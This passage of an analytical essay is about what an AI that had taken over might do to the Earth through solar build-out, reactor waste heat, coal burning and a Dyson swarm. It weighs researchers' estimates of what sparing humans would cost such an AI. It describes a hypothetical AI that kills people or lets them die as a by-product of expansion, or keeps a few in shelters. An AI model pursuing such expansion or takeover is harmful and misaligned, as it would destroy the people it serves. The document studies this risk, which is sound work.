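An AI might not start with the deserts, because long power lines take a lot of metal. Binder estimates that a solar power system with batteries takes about 4 days to generate the energy used to make it if the machines it powers are next to the panels, about 10 days if the power travels 1,000 kilometres, and 28 days if it travels 3,000. An AI in a hurry could move its factories to the desert, or it could lay panels around existing factories, ports and power lines, most of which are near where people live.

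Sheep can graze among the raised panels on many of today's solar farms, but very little would grow under a film stapled to the soil. Binder designs the film to last a year because he assumes the AI will have built several times as much by then. Even an AI that took no farmland could poison or bury a good deal of it. The film's light-absorbing layers contain poisonous lead, and Binder's list of materials for 1,000 TW includes about 61 million tonnes of it, along with 884 million tonnes of copper. Mines currently process around 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so that much copper would require digging up and crushing nearly 180 billion tonnes of rock.

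### If the power comes from reactors or from space

Fission and fusion plants need far less land, and receivers for power beamed down from satellites might too, but waste heat limits how much power they can all supply. Almost all the energy anyone uses eventually becomes heat, which a planet can shed only by radiating it to space. Adding heat warms the planet until it radiates heat as fast as it gains it.

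The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, gives a simple formula for the resulting surface temperature:

$$T = \left(\frac{F(1-\alpha) + p}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4} + 33$$

F is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the share of it that the Earth reflects, about 0.29. The extra power p is the heat from energy use divided by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun. The constant σ relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 degrees at the end account for the greenhouse effect. With p at zero, the formula gives 288 kelvin, or 15°C, which is close to the Earth's actual average surface temperature.

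If energy use releases heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the temperature rises by 0.6°C, and if the heat equals all of the absorbed sunlight, it rises by 48°C. The next table shows both cases, starting from the 20 TW that humanity uses now.

| Power | Doublings | Land needed, if solar | Warming, if reactors or beamed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0 | 0.5 million km² | 0.01°C |
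| 1,000 TW | 5.6 | 25 million km² | 0.5°C |
| 1,200 TW | 5.9 | 30 million km² | 0.6°C |
| 6,000 TW | 8.2 | All land | 3°C |
| 20,000 TW | 10 | More than all land | 10°C |
| 121,000 TW | 12.6 | More than all land | 48°C |

The warming figures include all the heat that the power supply releases on Earth. A present-day nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so an AI that used 1,000 TW of electricity from such plants would cause about three times the warming shown.

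They also leave out feedbacks, which would increase the warming. Warmer air, for instance, holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. One per cent of absorbed sunlight, or roughly 1,200 TW, is about 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is around three fifths of the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, and climate scientists' best estimate is that such a doubling would warm the planet by about 3°C. Warming at 1,200 TW would therefore probably be nearer 2°C than 0.6°C once the climate had adjusted.

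A lack of fuel wouldn't prevent this. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the deuterium in seawater, fusion could supply 1,000 TW for about 500 million years.

Heat that kills people would not necessarily damage an AI's hardware. With 48°C of warming, the average surface temperature would be about 63°C, and neither people nor crops could survive outdoors. Computer chips routinely run hotter than that. They would be harder to cool on a hotter planet, which gives an AI some reason to limit warming, but that reason could become important only at temperatures far above those that kill wheat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models Earth-like planets whose energy use keeps growing exponentially, and considers both the damage to living things and the eventual loss of liquid water.

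Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, points out that people would be unable to live on the planet long before then. But the calculation applies AI's growth rate to all the energy humanity uses, and only a small part of that has been growing so fast. If growth at the same rate started from the 50 gigawatts that data centres use, the surface would reach 100°C in a little over a century.

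Solar panels on the ground add much less heat than reactors, because they use sunlight that would have reached the ground anyway. Forest and dark soil absorb most of that sunlight and turn it into heat. A panel turns some of it into electricity first, which becomes heat wherever a machine uses it, so the total hardly changes. Panels warm the planet only if they are darker than the surface they cover.

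The difference is close to zero over forest but substantial over pale desert sand. If the sand reflects 35 per cent of the sunlight and the panel only 10 per cent, each square metre absorbs an extra 50 watts, which is more than the 40 watts of electricity that the panel produces. The net effect is somewhat smaller, since the air and clouds would have stopped some of the reflected light from escaping. Putting panels in deserts spares farmland but loses much of solar power's advantage on heat. However, panels can never add more heat than the sunlight that the ground used to reflect, whereas the heat from reactors has no such limit.

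### How quickly AI-run industry could grow

Nachtrieb and Smith report that human energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1964. At that rate, six doublings would take nearly two centuries. People who worry about industrial expansion expect AI to increase energy use much faster.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a shortage of workers limits growth today, because there is no point in building factories that nobody can staff. If robots and AIs did all the work, factories could build more robots and more factories. Growth would then depend on how long the equipment takes to reproduce itself. He estimates that time from the American government's 2017 tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others.

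The detailed version in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that plants run around the clock, that owners reinvest everything, and that technology doesn't improve beyond what automation requires. Output then doubles in about 11 months, or 14 months after allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining and fuel. If people also consume part of the output, doubling takes a little over two years. An AI with open-ended demand and no people to support would have a doubling time closer to the figures without consumption. The research group Forethought, in *The industrial explosion*, also concludes that robot factories using current physical technology could replicate themselves about once a year.

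Binder's plastic solar panels could multiply much faster. He calculates that a system with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines could double in as little as 16 days, even counting the factories that make it. This figure is a limit on speed rather than a forecast. Nobody has yet deployed the panels' light-absorbing material at scale, and Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could slow everything else down.

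If its power use doubled every year, an AI that began with humanity's 20 TW would reach 1,000 TW in under six years and match the sunlight the Earth absorbs in under thirteen. An AI that started with the power data centres use now would first need almost nine doublings to reach 20 TW. The starting point matters less than it might seem, partly because an AI that had taken over could presumably use the existing grid.

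The first few doublings would probably be the slowest. In Binder's model of the change from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, because the industry is already large and expanding it takes a lot of capital. Robot production starts from almost nothing, and the machine tools needed to build more robots are scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The worst shortage is of high-precision reducers, gears that let a fast motor move a joint slowly and accurately. Their supply currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output.

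Raw materials could also limit growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. With his solar power system, known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at about 100 TW, and tin would become a constraint near 1,000 TW. He suggests getting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. None of these shortages looks like a permanent obstacle, although each substitute would take time to develop.

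Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. Binder replies that they are in effect predicting that AI won't automate everything, and his tables can't show whether it will. A comment published alongside Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly argues that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

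This objection is serious for a forecast of the next decade, but less so here, because the settler comparison begins after a takeover and so assumes a very capable AI. However, an AI good enough at persuasion and hacking to take power could still be short of robots, and it would then depend on human workers for a while. Slower growth would give people longer to adapt or resist, but the AI would eventually reach the same scale. If its energy use doubled every five years, it would still reach 1,000 TW in under 30 years.

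### Burning forests or burning coal

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to humans would burn the biosphere for fuel. The Sun has far more energy, but Soares says the AI could take both, and would gain from burning living things as long as this yields more energy than it takes to collect them. He recalls, though he says he hasn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day.

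His memory is not far off. Plants on land contain very roughly 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 115 megajoules of fuel per square metre of land. A sunny site receives about 17 megajoules of sunlight per square metre a day, so the ratio of stored fuel to daily sunlight is nearer seven than ten. It would be well above ten in a dense forest and much lower in a wheat field.

All those plants together contain about as much energy as humanity now uses in 27 years. That might be useful to an AI in its first years, and Soares is surely right that it is worth the effort of collecting, since people have burned wood for as long as they have had fire. But an AI using 1,000 TW would exhaust the whole supply in about six months. Human bodies would add almost nothing, since all eight billion contain only enough energy to cover about three days of humanity's present use.

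But gathering wood would be a poor use of the AI's machines. A power station might turn the 115 megajoules from an average square metre into 45 megajoules of electricity. One of Binder's panels on the same spot would produce that much in 13 days and keep producing. Coal is also a better fuel than wood. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the coal in the ground contains about 34 times as much energy as all the plants on land, and it lies in thick seams instead of being scattered over continents. If an AI cleared a forest, it would more likely be to use the ground than to burn the wood. Many American settlers also cleared forest for the ground. They killed the trees by cutting a ring around the bark, and burned the logs where they lay.

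Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares, calls the energy from harvesting the biosphere a "rounding error." He thinks industrial by-products are a much greater danger, and a more plausible one than an AI blocking the Sun. He writes that an AI developing as fast as possible would "wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people," even if avoiding this would delay it by only a month or so.

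The calculations above favour Christiano, and coal makes his case stronger. Binder sets fossil fuels aside largely because burning them on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, but an AI indifferent to humans wouldn't share this concern. In his estimates for existing technology, before construction delays, an economy running on fossil fuels doubles in about 11 months, and one running on solar panels and batteries in about 18. If an AI got 1,000 TW from coal, it would emit some 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, somewhat more than people have emitted in total since 1850. The coal in the ground would last about 18 years at that rate. The climate could therefore become unlivable while most farmland had no panels on it and waste heat was still a minor problem.

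An AI might not use coal if it could make solar film that multiplied in weeks, but the main by-products might then be lead and mine waste. Nobody knows which technologies it would use. But most of the candidates damage the places where people live and grow food, and an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to choose the cleanest.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agrees in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that AIs with no motive to keep humans alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion. He adds that an AI with a very slight motive might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Similarly, many Native Americans on reservations in the late nineteenth century lived on government rations because settlers had taken or ruined the land that had fed them.

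## Whether an AI would expand into space and leave the Earth alone

An AI whose industry was ruining the Earth could build its next factory in space. Yudkowsky writes that people who want AI to advance as fast as possible often argue against worrying, because the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth.

The energy available in space does support the view that an AI would expand there and leave the Earth alone. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of that. Solar panels in the right orbit have no nights or cloudy days, machines can work in a vacuum, and nobody lives on Mercury or the asteroids.

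| Place | Mass (billion billion tonnes) | Energy to lift 1 kg clear of its gravity | Sunlight per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5,970 | 63 MJ | 1,360 W |
| Moon | 73 | 2.8 MJ | 1,360 W |
| Mercury | 330 | 9 MJ | 9,000 W |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 | Close to zero for most asteroids | About 190 W |

Space has a less clear advantage in matter. Most of the solar system's mass is hydrogen and helium in the Sun and the giant planets, where strong gravity makes it hard to extract. The Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the inner solar system. But lifting a kilogram off the Earth takes seven times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury, so an AI that wanted building material in space would use less energy getting it elsewhere.

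### Why an AI could take both

An AI could get nearly all its resources from space and still take the Earth's. Soares makes this point when he discusses burning forests in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and Yudkowsky gives a similar reply to the argument from space. The solar system is so large that the Earth would supply only a small part of an AI's resources, but the AI would need some other reason to give up that part.

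This reply assumes that the AI's demand is open-ended. An AI that wanted a million times as much power as humanity uses now, and no more, could get it from about one part in 19 million of the Sun's light without noticeably darkening the Earth. For an AI with a fixed target, even an enormous one, space could make the Earth's resources unnecessary.

An AI that wanted all the sunlight it could get would build a Dyson swarm, a mass of orbiting collectors that captures much or all of a star's light. Soares points out that this would kill people even if no machine touched the Earth, because the planet would freeze.

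Whether the Earth froze would depend on where the swarm sent its waste heat. If a complete swarm at Mercury's distance radiated the heat evenly outwards, its outer surface would be at about 360°C. The Earth would receive roughly as much energy as it does now, but as infrared, so it might stay above freezing in permanent darkness. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says the Earth needs sunlight "not transformed to infrared." If the AI pointed its radiators away from the Earth, or used much of the energy to fire spacecraft out of the solar system, the land would freeze within weeks. Crops would die in both cases, since plants can't grow on infrared.

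### Leaving a gap in the swarm

The AI could leave a gap in the swarm so that sunlight still reached the Earth. Yudkowsky estimates that the AI would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, the share that the Earth intercepts. A simple hole would let out far more light than that, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth. For everyone on the day side to see the whole Sun, a hole at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. It would take up about 14 millionths of the swarm's area, or 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure.

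Most of the light passing through the hole would miss the Earth, however, and the AI could catch it with more collectors further out, arranged around the beam. The loss would then fall almost to Yudkowsky's figure.

The gap would also have to move, because collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days and would keep overtaking the Earth. The AI couldn't simply leave the Earth's orbital plane empty either. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), a report on work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, explains that a swarm needs orbits at many tilts to catch light going in all directions, and every orbit around the Sun crosses the Earth's orbital plane somewhere.

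Collectors could instead turn edge-on whenever they were about to cast a shadow on the Earth. A collector orbiting in the same plane as the Earth would have to do this for about six and a half hours every 116 days. Scheduling this looks easy for anything able to build the swarm, but the AI would have to plan for it, because a swarm designed only to collect as much light as possible would not leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight.

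### What companies have put into orbit

So far companies have put only a few small computers in space. Starcloud, an American start-up, ran an advanced AI chip on a satellite in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites*. Google launched a prototype satellite for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026, and at the end of the month the AI model on board answered a request for a haiku. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that the satellite generates at most one kilowatt, about as much as a toaster uses, and can run only one of its four AI chips at a time, for about 20 minutes.

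SpaceX has much bigger plans. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, authorised the company to launch up to a million satellites as orbiting data centres. SpaceX calls the project Starmind and intends to launch the first satellite in late 2027. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) calculates that the full constellation would supply its computers with about three times as much power as all of today's data centres use, but describes it as "almost entirely unbuilt." Even the full 175 gigawatts would be less than 1 per cent of the power humanity uses. Google next plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027.

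Cost is the main obstacle. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Launches now cost about $1,500 a kilogram, and the study finds that orbital data centres would cost the same as those on Earth if that fell to around $100. Reaching that price depends on SpaceX making its largest rocket, Starship, reusable many times over. The study forecasts little computing in orbit before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, but suggests that space could house much of the new capacity built during the 2030s. A commenter on the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that some of the study's assumptions favour orbit, including that chips become obsolete just as the satellites wear out.

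Companies also want to build data centres in space because building them on the ground has become difficult. New data centres wait years for a connection to the power grid. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that satellite executives think this strengthens the case for orbit. SpaceX has advertised the "infinite real estate" in space as a way to escape the backlash, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*.

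Industry is already moving towards space partly because people on the Earth can refuse to have it nearby. After a takeover, they could not refuse. An AI that ignored voters and planning rules would lack one of the main reasons companies now have for leaving, and it could build on the ground more easily than they can. Orbit would still offer more sunlight, but the AI would have to weigh that against the effort of launching everything.

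### Why growth would begin on the Earth

All existing mines, chip factories and launch sites are on the Earth, so an AI would have to start here. How much it would have to build before moving into space depends on whether it launched finished machines or a small factory that could make more machines from rock found there.

Launching everything into space would be slow and polluting. Forethought estimates that each Starship launch uses 4,500 tonnes of fuel and oxygen to carry a payload of 150 tonnes. About a fifth of that propellant is methane, which provides roughly 330 megajoules for each kilogram that reaches low orbit. In the study's slower scenario, 1,095 launches deliver about 4 gigawatts of computing, or 3.7 megawatts per launch. A satellite would therefore need about five months to generate as much energy as its launch used. That would be fast enough for an industry that doubled once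 a year. But Binder's plastic solar panels would generate the energy used to make them in only four to ten days, so an AI that wanted to grow quickly would have a strong reason to cover the ground with them first.

Putting 1,000 TW into orbit in this way would take about 270 million launches and some 40 billion tonnes of hardware, all made from material mined on the Earth. If the methane came from gas wells, the rockets would emit around 740 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a quarter of what people have emitted since 1850. A large industry in orbit could therefore seriously damage the Earth's climate even if it spared the farmland.

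A self-copying factory would need much less from the Earth. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites a 1980 design for a factory of about 500 tonnes that could reproduce itself in space, although each copy would take 500 years, mostly because the factory would gather fuel slowly. The paper's own plan for Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. If those panels weighed as much per square metre as the collectors the paper describes, the panels and a 500-tonne factory would fill about 30 Starships. Getting them from low orbit to Mercury would take more launches, but even 300 launches would use only about as much energy as humanity now uses in twelve minutes.

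Launch energy would therefore be no obstacle to getting started. Designing the factory is much harder, because it would have to make all its own parts from raw rock, and nobody has come close to building a machine that can do this. Chips are probably the hardest parts to make, since they require thousands of specialised suppliers. An AI might send chips from the Earth for years while its factories in space made the heavy parts. In that case, its growth in space would require more chip factories on the Earth.

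So an AI might need little more on the Earth than today's industry and a better space programme. But it might build much more than it needed. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers, before robots replaced them. The AI could do this straight away, with existing factories, while still working out how to mine Mercury.

### Taking Mercury apart

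Armstrong and Sandberg, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were studying why we see no sign of aliens, not AI takeover. They argued that the absence is more puzzling than it looks because an advanced civilisation could spread to other galaxies quite easily. They calculated that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. To collect that much energy, the civilisation in their scenario dismantles Mercury and turns it into a Dyson swarm.

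Machines on Mercury would mine rock, launch it into space and make it into collectors, which would beam power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches Mercury as useful power;
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material, at 9 megajoules a kilogram;
- half of the planet is suitable for making collectors;
- turning rock into working collectors takes five years.

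Half of Mercury, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. At that distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector would supply about 300 watts for launching. In a year it could launch 1,050 kilograms of rock, half of it usable, which is enough for about 135 more square metres:

$$\frac{300 \times 3.16\times10^{7}}{9\times10^{6}} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3.92} \approx 135$$

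Because the return on energy is so large, the five-year processing time limits the project's speed. Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. If processing took six months instead, the job would take less than ten years.

Their plan doesn't account for heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, points out that towards the end much of the Sun's power would be going to one small planet. If all of it turned into heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000. If the mines released as much heat as the energy they put into lifting rock, keeping the surface at 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of rock, would stretch the work to about 850 years. Even machines that could work at 4,000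 kelvin would need about 50 years.

The criticism weakens the timetable more than the idea of a swarm, because the collectors could be much thinner. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over struts. If the collectors weighed a hundredth as much, the AI could lift enough material for them in about 14 years at 2,000 kelvin. The asteroid belt could also supply enough. Its mass, spread over the same sphere, would make an iron sheet seven thousandths of a millimetre thick. Small, scattered bodies are also much easier to keep cool than a planet.

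An AI could therefore build a swarm without the Earth's matter, but the Earth might become uninhabitable while it did so. According to the blog post's reading of the paper's graph, the Mercury project would take about a decade to reach 6,500 TW, the amount of sunlight that falls on the planet's surface. In the same decade, industry on the Earth that doubled every year could reach 20,000 TW. If that power came from reactors, its waste heat would warm the Earth by about 10°C. The Earth would become unlivable before Mercury became the better source of power.

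An AI could avoid this by limiting industry on the Earth until industry in space catches up. Soares argues that it might not wait, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. A faster start would let the AI's probes reach more of them. This matters only to an AI whose goals extend that far, but an impatient AI with no interest in galaxies would not want to wait either.

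### What open land did for people in the east

When Georgia's settlers demanded the Cherokee's land, the United States had a great deal of other land further west. The Louisiana Purchase had roughly doubled the country's area in 1803, a generation before the removals. Many white Georgians did move west, but others wanted the neighboring Cherokee farms, which were closer to markets and had gold under them. The government sent the Cherokee to the open land in the west, and from 1889 settlers took much of that land too.

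Cheap land in the west did eventually relieve some of the pressure on land in the east. In the nineteenth century, hill farmers in New England could not compete with grain and wool from the new western farms. Many stopped farming, and forest grew back over their fields. But the land stayed in white ownership and was not returned to the native peoples whose ancestors had lived there. Even if it had been, that would have come too late for those whom colonists had killed.

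An AI expanding into space would have an easier choice than settlers moving west, since nobody lives on Mercury to be displaced. But its expansion could still harm those left behind. Unlike a farm in Ohio, which took no sunlight from fields in Massachusetts, a solar collector near Mercury can shade the Earth.

Expanding into space might still relieve pressure on the Earth if building here became harder than building there. Every factory on the Earth adds heat to a planet that is increasingly hard to keep cool, and anything it makes for use elsewhere has to escape the Earth's gravity. In space, an AI could radiate its waste heat away directly. It would also have good reason to use power where it collected it. The head of Starcloud says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Greetings, Earthlings* that beaming power down to the Earth loses most of it, which is why his company wants to put the computers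 in orbit instead.

Where an AI chose to build would matter most while it had few machines. A robot clearing farmland in Ohio could not also be building solar collectors near Mercury, so the AI would send each new robot wherever it would add most to growth. Once the AI's factories in space could run without supplies from the Earth, the best place would usually be in space. Industry on the Earth might then stop expanding, and if it stopped early enough, people might keep most of their farmland.

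The AI could leave the Earth alone indefinitely if it needed only a fixed amount of resources. If its demand was open-ended, growth in space would eventually slow as the best sites filled up, and machines would become available for poorer ones. The AI might then want the Earth more for its rock and metal than for its sunlight. A complete swarm of solar collectors could collect in about a week enough energy to take the whole planet apart. Heat would stretch the work to about 15,000 years if the surface stayed at 2,000 kelvin, but nobody could live on a surface that hot.

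## What keeping humans alive would cost an AI, and whether it would pay

An AI could avoid killing people by building more slowly, leaving a gap in its swarm, or moving everyone somewhere safe before the Earth became unlivable. The cost of sparing is the share of its resources that an AI would give up by keeping humans alive. Most people who have tried to estimate it think it is tiny.

In his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that an AI would have to give up between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources to keep humans alive, mostly because of delay. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable enough for human survival would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year, and says that people who expect AI to advance as abruptly as Soares does should expect a delay of hours or days. Greenblatt reaches a similar answer in *Notes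 on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would reduce what the AI could eventually have by well under a billionth.

### Why the cost is mostly delay

Food and sunlight for humans would take a negligible share of the resources of an AI that could spread to other galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, containing at least 10^21 stars. By letting humans keep the Sun forever, such an AI would therefore give up at most one in 10^21 of the stars it could reach.

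Waiting costs far more than that, because the expansion of space is carrying galaxies out of reach. A light signal sent today could eventually reach any galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light years. If we measure on a map of where the galaxies are now, that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of volume lost is three times the share of radius lost:

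$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta r}{r} = \frac{3 \times 1}{16.5\times10^{9}} \approx \frac{1}{5.5\times10^{9}}$$

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. Slower probes would hardly change this fraction. A probe travelling at half the speed of light can reach only half as far, but that distance also shrinks half as fast.

An AI that delays by a month then loses about one part in 60 billion. Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth corresponds to delays of between five years and a little under two days, which includes his guess of about a month. The calculation assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled, and if the model is wrong, the AI might lose even less by waiting.

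The calculation would be different for an AI that cared only about the solar system, although the numbers happen to be similar. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so starting to capture its light a year later would also mean losing one part in 5 billion of it. Permanently leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean losing about as much as in a two-year delay.

Both calculations assume that the AI is patient. If it valued each year's results 5 per cent less than the previous year's, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4 per cent of the total value, some 250 million times as much as a patient AI would lose. Even a discount of about a thousandth of 1 per cent a year would raise the loss to roughly one part in a million. Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the main reasons why a slight wish to keep humans alive might not be enough. He adds that very impatient AIs would gain less from a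 takeover, since much of the value might be gone by the time they finished, and would be more willing to make deals with humans instead.

A patient AI might want to wait anyway. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argues that humanity has little reason to rush into space, because the galaxies lost each year are a tiny fraction of the total. A year spent on better spacecraft is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. The same reasoning applies to an AI about to send probes that it can never call back. If it would spend a few months checking their design in any case, it could move people to safety in the meantime and lose almost nothing.

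### A livable Earth, shelters or stored minds

How much the AI would have to give up depends on what it tries to preserve. In Greenblatt's ranking of three possibilities, it would give up the most by keeping the Earth itself in good condition, and less by keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecks the planet. He thinks it would give up the least by scanning people's brains and running them as software. This is known as uploading, and it is far beyond anything neuroscientists can do now.

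| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's estimate | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| A livable Earth | Less than 3 years' delay, probably less than 1 | Probably under 1 in 5 billion |
| People in shelters | Probably less than 1 month's delay | Under 1 in 60 billion |
| Uploaded minds only | About a trillionth of resources, perhaps less | 1 in a trillion |

The estimate for a livable Earth may be optimistic. An AI that limited industry here would have to wait for industry in space to catch up, which could take decades if heat slowed the dismantling of Mercury. But a patient AI would still lose little, since a delay of 50 years would mean a loss of one part in 100 million.

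Greenblatt imagines the AI expanding at full speed until its industry is large enough to build the shelters quickly, then pausing for as long as it takes to get people inside before it resumes. Feeding people would take more resources than any other ongoing need. Eight billion people need only 0.8 TW of food energy, but if the AI grew crops under lamps and 1 per cent of the electricity ended up as food, it would need 80 TW, four times as much power as humanity uses today. That would be 8 per cent of the power of an AI with 1,000 TW, but the share would shrink as the AI's industry grew. If its power would otherwise double every year, feeding people would set the AI back about six weeks in total.

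Getting everyone inside within a month looks harder. The AI would have to move about 270 million people a day, roughly twenty times as many as airlines now carry, and many would refuse to go. Building shelters where people already live would help. A year seems a safer guess than a month, though the extra time would matter little to a patient AI.

Uploading may save less than the table indicates. In a later exchange, Greenblatt points out that scanning everyone would also take time, so the delay could be about the same. An upload also may not count as survival. Greenblatt counts it as death if the person didn't consent and wouldn't accept it after thinking it over, and he also counts a stored scan that nobody ever runs as death. A commenter on his post said that many religious people would rather die than be uploaded. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might choose the least demanding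 option that satisfied its own idea of keeping them alive, without asking whether they agreed.

### When the AI would pay

An AI would spare humans if it valued their survival more than whatever it had to give up. Let V(x) be how well the AI's other goals do with a share x of all the resources it could reach, let c be the cost of sparing, and let h be the value it places on human survival, measured on the same scale as V. Then it spares them if:

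$$h > V(1) - V(1-c)$$

If value is proportional to resources, the right-hand side equals c, which is one part in 60 billion for a month's delay. If value levels off as resources grow, the right-hand side can be far smaller. But if h is zero and more resources are always at least slightly better, the AI never gives up resources to keep humans alive, however small c is.

Yudkowsky has this last case in mind when he compares the Earth's sunlight with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Yudkowsky says that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he is rich. He would have to want to, and his wealth does very little to make him want to.

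He means this only as an answer to the argument from the size of the solar system, and it succeeds as one. He also addresses the hope that an AI might spare us through carelessness with its resources. If Arnault gave away $77 at random until he had nothing left, he could make only about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are many more possible things than that to spend $77 on.

Christiano accepts that the AI would need some wish to keep humans alive, but thinks a very weak one would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He argues that people would spend much more than this on many things they barely care about, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a billionth is only $100,000 a year, which might pay for a small animal sanctuary. Builders often bury ants' nests without a thought, but in Germany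 volunteers move the nests of protected wood ants out of the way first.

Humanity is a favourable example, though, because among billions of people with different tastes, almost any cause can find someone willing to give it $100. A single AI might have no eccentric minority. On the other hand, Yudkowsky's random gifts are an unfavourable comparison, because humans would not be a random thing for the AI to spend resources on. They built it, wrote most of what it learned from, and would be living on the site of its first factories.

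Arnault also turns down strangers because reading all their letters would take up his whole life, which has little to do with the $77. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are generally bad at acting on very small priorities, because arranging anything takes more effort than the priority is worth. He thinks it possible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive and never act on it. An AI planning to cover the Earth with factories would have to take account of the people on it anyway, if only to predict what they would do.

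### What it means to care slightly

Much of the disagreement is about what an AI would do for humans if it cared about them only slightly. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Unless the shopper gets tired of peaches, they spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. In the same way, an AI that cared slightly about the Earth might compare it with the galaxy it could have instead, and choose the galaxy every time.

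Greenblatt replies that this describes a slight preference, whereas he means a willingness to set aside a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and says even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. The commenter agrees that people often behave like this, as do groups that bargain over a shared budget, but thinks it poorly describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Another commenter finds it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to large numbers as humans are.

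The size of the universe affects the two kinds of caring in opposite ways. Suppose an AI would give up at most a thousand stars to keep humans alive. If it could never leave the solar system, it would give up the Sun and everything around it, which is more than enough. But an AI that could reach 10^21 stars would lose about 17 billion of them with each month of delay, so it would accept a delay of only about a sixth of a second. If sheltering eight billion people takes six weeks, that is enough time to shelter a few hundred.

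People who take comfort from the size of the universe assume that an AI would set aside a share of its resources for humans. If its concern for humans has a fixed value instead, a bigger universe leaves humans worse off. It also becomes more likely that the AI would save a small group, which would avoid extinction, and let nearly everyone else die.

A third commenter suggests possibilities in between. An AI might care slightly about so many things that the tiny share it set aside for humans would be too small to cover the loss from the delay. Or it might care about humans in general but not especially about the ones alive now. It could then decide to use the planet for some other collection of matter, perhaps including better-designed humans.

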